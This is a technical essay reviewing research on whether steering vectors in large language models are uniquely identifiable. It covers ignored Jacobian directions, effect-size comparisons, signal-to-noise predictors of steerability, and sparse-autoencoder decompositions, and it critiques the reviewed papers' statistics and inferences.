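A steering vector can outperform every comparison direction without being the only vector that would have worked. If many vectors have the same effect, we can't tell from the effect which of them the model uses for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are normally non-identifiable, meaning that a model's outputs are not enough to determine a unique vector.

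### Directions that later layers ignore

For a small multiplier $\lambda$, steering changes the next-token scores roughly in proportion to the vector:

$$o\approx o_0+\lambda Jv$$

Here $o_0$ contains the unsteered scores. The Jacobian $J$ is a table showing how much each token's score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. If later layers ignore some direction $v_0$, then $Jv_0=0$, and for any number $\beta$

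$$J(v+\beta v_0)=Jv$$

So infinitely many vectors, pointing in different directions, have the same effect as $v$. This is Venkatesh and Kurapath's main proposition. It assumes that the layers are smooth enough for the approximation, that prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that steering can change the output at all.

The proof also requires at least one direction that doesn't affect the model's scores, and the model's size doesn't guarantee one. A model typically has many more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so every direction could affect its scores at least slightly. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore rely on the Jacobian having a low effective rank, meaning that only a few directions affect the scores appreciably. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so the same direction has to leave the scores unchanged on all of them.

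Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the ignored space indirectly, by recording activations on 200 prompts and counting the directions in which the activations varied. They found 57 to 63 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 directions around their average, so most of the space would look empty in any model. Later layers might also respond strongly to a direction in which activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that later layers ignore.

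### What the added vectors changed

The researchers built mean-difference vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using 50 prompt pairs each. They then added random vectors perpendicular to each one and scored the steered text with ready-made classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

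With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. Two groups of 100 independent responses with no real difference would have an average absolute $d$ of about 0.11, so adding random vectors had little or no measurable effect on the traits. A larger test with 50 random vectors was less clear, because the average exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

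In another test, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to variable classifier scores, but more variable scores increase the standard deviation, which should make $d$ smaller.

The next-token scores show that the models weren't ignoring the added vectors. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved these scores 54% to 105% as far as steering itself did.

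Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further still, but the replacement also removes the steering vector's own effect. For formality in Llama, the steering vector moved the scores by 119 and the added vector by 64. If those changes are perpendicular, the replacement should move the scores by $\sqrt{119^2+64^2}\approx135$, and it moved them by 137. The same calculation comes within 15% of the measured value in all ten cases, so the comparison doesn't show that the models suppress the added vectors.

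Their explanation is that adding a random vector makes small changes across the vocabulary without increasing or decreasing the trait. This is plausible, but it supports a weaker claim than the proposition, because the predictions still change and the trait score doesn't measure most of that change.

### Similar outputs from nearly opposite vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each mean-difference vector with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet every effect size $d$ between text steered with one vector and text steered with the other was below 0.27.

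The most striking pair, for sentiment in Llama, had a cosine of −0.54 and a $d$ of 0.19. If both vectors have length 1, the second is

$$v_2=-0.54\,v_1+0.84\,w$$

where $w$ is perpendicular to $v_1$. For the two to have the same effect under the linear approximation, $w$ would need about 1.8 times the effect of $v_1$, enough to cancel the negative part and replace it. Such a direction could exist, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much. A principal component also has no natural sign, so the method could equally well have returned the opposite vector.

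The comparison with unsteered text is therefore essential. If steering raised a trait by only $d=0.15$, two steered conditions could easily be within 0.2 of each other, and so could a steered and an unsteered condition. The paper plots classifier scores at multipliers from 0 to 3, but its tables of effect sizes only compare steered conditions with each other. To support its claim that the vectors reliably change behaviour, it should also report the effect size between steered and unsteered text.

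### What remains after removing the ignored part

If $v_0$ has no effect on later layers, $v+v_0$ still works because it contains $v$, and $v_0$ alone would do nothing. So adding $v_0$ without changing the effect doesn't show that a vector for a different concept would work as well.

The ambiguity is also removable. All the vectors that the proposition counts as equivalent share the same active part, which is

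$$v_{\text{active}}=J^{+}Jv$$

where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian. This formula discards whatever the output scores ignore and gives the shortest vector with the same effect. For many prompts, one can stack their Jacobians and do the same calculation. In practice, someone has to choose how small a response counts as being ignored, but within the small-step approximation behaviour does single out a vector up to scale.

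A unique vector can still encode an artifact. For example, only a small part of Gao and colleagues' vector affected the answer scores, and that part carried nearly all of the vector's bias towards particular letters.

The ignored part, $v_0$, matters more when someone uses the vector as a probe. If $v_0$ is perpendicular to $v$ and three times as long, $v + v_0$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with $v$, although both steer identically. Activations might vary along $v_0$ with some formatting feature that later layers no longer use. A monitor using $v + v_0$ would then mostly detect formatting, and no steering test would reveal the problem.

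Larger steps don't always follow this algebra. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, an optimisation procedure started from a vector that made the model write code and found hundreds of perpendicular vectors with much the same effect. They were much longer than the original, and some stopped working when shortened to its length. The average of the first two produced code only some of the time, and the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal, though lengthening the averages brought the code back. If the vectors had all worked by the same linear effect, their averages would have worked without lengthening. Many different vectors can therefore work at large steps, but ignored directions alone don't explain why.

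### Agreement between methods and training runs

Independently trained vectors give better evidence of the same problem. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B example inputs and outputs of a function known only by a codename. They trained a vector, added at the codename, to make the model predict the outputs. The steered model could then describe the function in words or code, although it had never been trained to do so.

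An obvious alternative, the average activation on the function's real name minus the activation on the codename, also worked well in early layers. But the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it, no higher than with the equivalent vectors for other functions. Retraining with a different random seed also gave a vector with a noticeably different direction.

Directions that the model ignores could explain part of the disagreement between seeds. Gradient descent can't adjust the part of a vector that has no effect on the output, so if training starts from a random vector, that part stays random. To test this explanation, one could remove that part from each vector and compare the vectors again. If they then agreed, training would have reached the same solution from each seed; otherwise, there would be several different ways to produce the behaviour.

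Steering vectors can also have similar average effects without being equivalent. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from different prompt formats steered about equally well on average, and the correlations between their success across datasets were often above 0.8. But across individual questions the correlations were much more mixed, and several involving the format with five worked examples were negative, so the vectors often succeeded on different questions.

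Two vectors can also have a high cosine without encoding the same concept. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used AxBench vectors for different concepts that shared one set of negative examples within each genre. The median cosine between vectors in the same genre was 0.73. Subtracting the same negatives gives these vectors a common part, which raises their cosine. When the paper tested whether explanations identified the right concept, it used alternatives from the same genre, so the common part alone couldn't identify the right answer.

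*From Stories to Features* (2026) built 1,036 concept vectors from stories and tested whether close neighbours were really different. In Qwen3-8B, the vectors for warmth and empathy had a cosine of 0.943. Splitting each concept's stories in half showed how far its vector moved because of sampling noise. In all three models tested, the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times this noise, so the data can separate two directions about 19 degrees apart. The difference might still come from how stories about warmth and empathy are written, and a steering test might not distinguish the two vectors.

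### Geometry that predicts steering

A researcher can partly predict from the activations whether a vector will steer well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* predicted this from the gap between the average positive and negative activations along the steering vector, measured in standard deviations.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

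$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The ratio is the squared length of the mean-difference vector $\mu$ divided by the total variance within the two classes. Across datasets and layers, it correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82 in each model. The average cosine between the pair differences and their mean correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82.

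These predictors help a researcher decide which vectors to try, but raising a predictor's value may not improve the vector. In the prompt-format comparison, adding an instruction made the pair differences much more consistent. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, the vector from just ten pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. Yet the formats with an instruction steered no better overall. The instruction's wording is the same in every pair, so it can make the differences more consistent without making the behaviour easier to steer, much as fixed wrappers did for evaluation awareness.

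*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that, across 24 families of concepts, steering worked better when the concept aligned with the matrix that converts activations into token scores. This explains why some concepts are easy to steer, but a vector for an artifact such as the letter "B" could also align with that matrix.

### Tests with a known answer

In a real model, nobody knows the true direction for honesty, so Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial activations with a known target feature $v_0$:

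$$x=\alpha v_0+\sum_i\beta_i v_i$$

They drew $\alpha$ from a distribution with a higher average for positive examples than for negative ones. The background coefficients $\beta_i$ came from the same distribution in both classes, and only 20 to 120 background features were active in any example. They varied the number of dimensions, the overlap between features and the gap in average $\alpha$ between the classes, across 6,000 runs of 400 pairs each. The cosine between $\mu$ and $v_0$ had a rank correlation of 0.91 with SNR and 0.90 with the average pair cosine.

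Simple algebra predicts this result. With $n$ examples per class, sampling noise adds a random part to $\mu$ whose squared length is about the denominator of SNR divided by $n$. When the rest of $\mu$ is the target, this gives

$$\cos^2(\mu,v_0)\approx1-\frac{1}{n\cdot\text{SNR}}$$

With 400 pairs and an SNR of 0.01, the cosine is about 0.87. A higher SNR means less sampling noise and so better recovery of the target.

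SNR stops tracking recovery when an artifact also separates the classes. The experiment had no artifact because the background was the same in both classes. Suppose the target has a gap of 1 between the classes and a perpendicular artifact has a gap of 2. Ignoring sampling noise, the artifact increases $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ from 1 to 5 and leaves the variance within each class unchanged. SNR becomes five times as large, but recovery, measured by the cosine with the target, falls from 1 to 0.45. A ground-truth test that planted artifacts of different sizes would be much more relevant to naming a vector than this experiment is.

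Other theory asks what data could identify concepts in the first place. Joshi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of success. In the stronger kind, a method recovers each concept's direction, though perhaps in a different order and at a different scale, so each learned vector steers one concept. In the weaker kind, the method recovers only mixtures:

$$\hat a_k=\sum_j L_{jk}\,a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the true direction of concept $j$, and $L_{jk}$ is its weight in learned vector $k$. A single learned vector could change every concept at once. Separating the concepts requires, for each one, pairs that differ only in that concept. Removing the part of the vector that has no effect on behaviour wouldn't separate them, because the other concepts in the mixture do affect it.

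### Breaking a vector into parts

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few components at a time:

$$f(a)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f(a)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and training pushes most of the others to zero too. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one component, and researchers label each component by looking at the text that activates it. If an "honesty" vector contained a large component for bulleted lists, researchers could see the artifact directly.

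Feeding the steering vector into the autoencoder doesn't reliably reveal this. When Mayne and colleagues tried it with their corrigibility vector, the two strongest components were 95.04 and 36.34, but a vector of all zeros gave 89.06 and 35.94 for the same components. These values came mostly from the fixed term $b_{\text{enc}}$, which normally offsets a part that all activations share. Subtracting the negative examples' activations from the positive examples' removes that part, and lengthening the vector doesn't restore it.

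The autoencoder also can't represent a component that the vector reduces. One component was active on the negative corrigibility prompts, so the vector pointed away from it, but the autoencoder gave it a value of zero. Another component, nearly opposite to the first (cosine −0.82), appeared to be part of the vector even though it rarely activated on either set of prompts. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the results.

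Hiramatsu and colleagues instead trained a small autoencoder, with 16 components, on the pair differences. For their vector contrasting PubMedQA with general instructions, the components they kept at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B included clinical treatment terms, references to research studies and frequent use of the word "patients". Steering with a single component had more consistent effects than steering with the whole vector. The average similarity between the concepts a judge identified in different responses was 0.406 for the components and 0.143 for the whole vector.

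This is useful evidence that the original vector was a mixture, but the list isn't a full inventory of artifacts. Language models judged which parts were relevant to the biomedical data, and the researchers dropped the rest, which could have included a part that encoded answer length. Filtering also accounted for some of the improvement in consistency.

Denoising a steering vector may make it cleaner only in the statistical sense. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored each component by the difference between its averages in the two classes, divided by its variance within them. They amplified the highest-scoring components, rebuilt the activations and computed new vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the new vectors raised the steering success rate by 2 to 16 percentage points across six concepts. Each concept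 had 50 test prompts, so the smallest gain amounted to one prompt, and the researchers tried many settings.

The scoring rule removes features that vary at random but not systematic artifacts, which also separate the classes. If every honest answer were longer, the length component would score highly and the method would amplify it. So better steering after this kind of denoising doesn't show that the vector has become more specific to its concept.

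### The response to small steps

Another internal check measures how much later activations change after a small step along a vector. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, researchers rotated early activations by different angles without changing their length, then measured the change near the end of the model. Mean-difference directions for contrasts such as English and Mandarin or Python and Haskell produced a strong response at much smaller angles than differences between random prompts did. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like the random ones.

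This check helps detect when a vector includes a direction the model ignores. The ignored part makes the vector longer without increasing its effect, so a step of the same size produces a weaker response. The check also casts some doubt on whether autoencoder components are the model's own units of computation, although a weak response at one early layer doesn't rule that out.

The test can't distinguish a concept from an artifact the model is sensitive to. Switching from English to Mandarin changes nearly every word, so a model has to respond to it, but it may respond just as strongly to an answer letter or a change of format. Measuring the response along known artifact directions from the same prompts would show whether the response along the concept's direction stands out.
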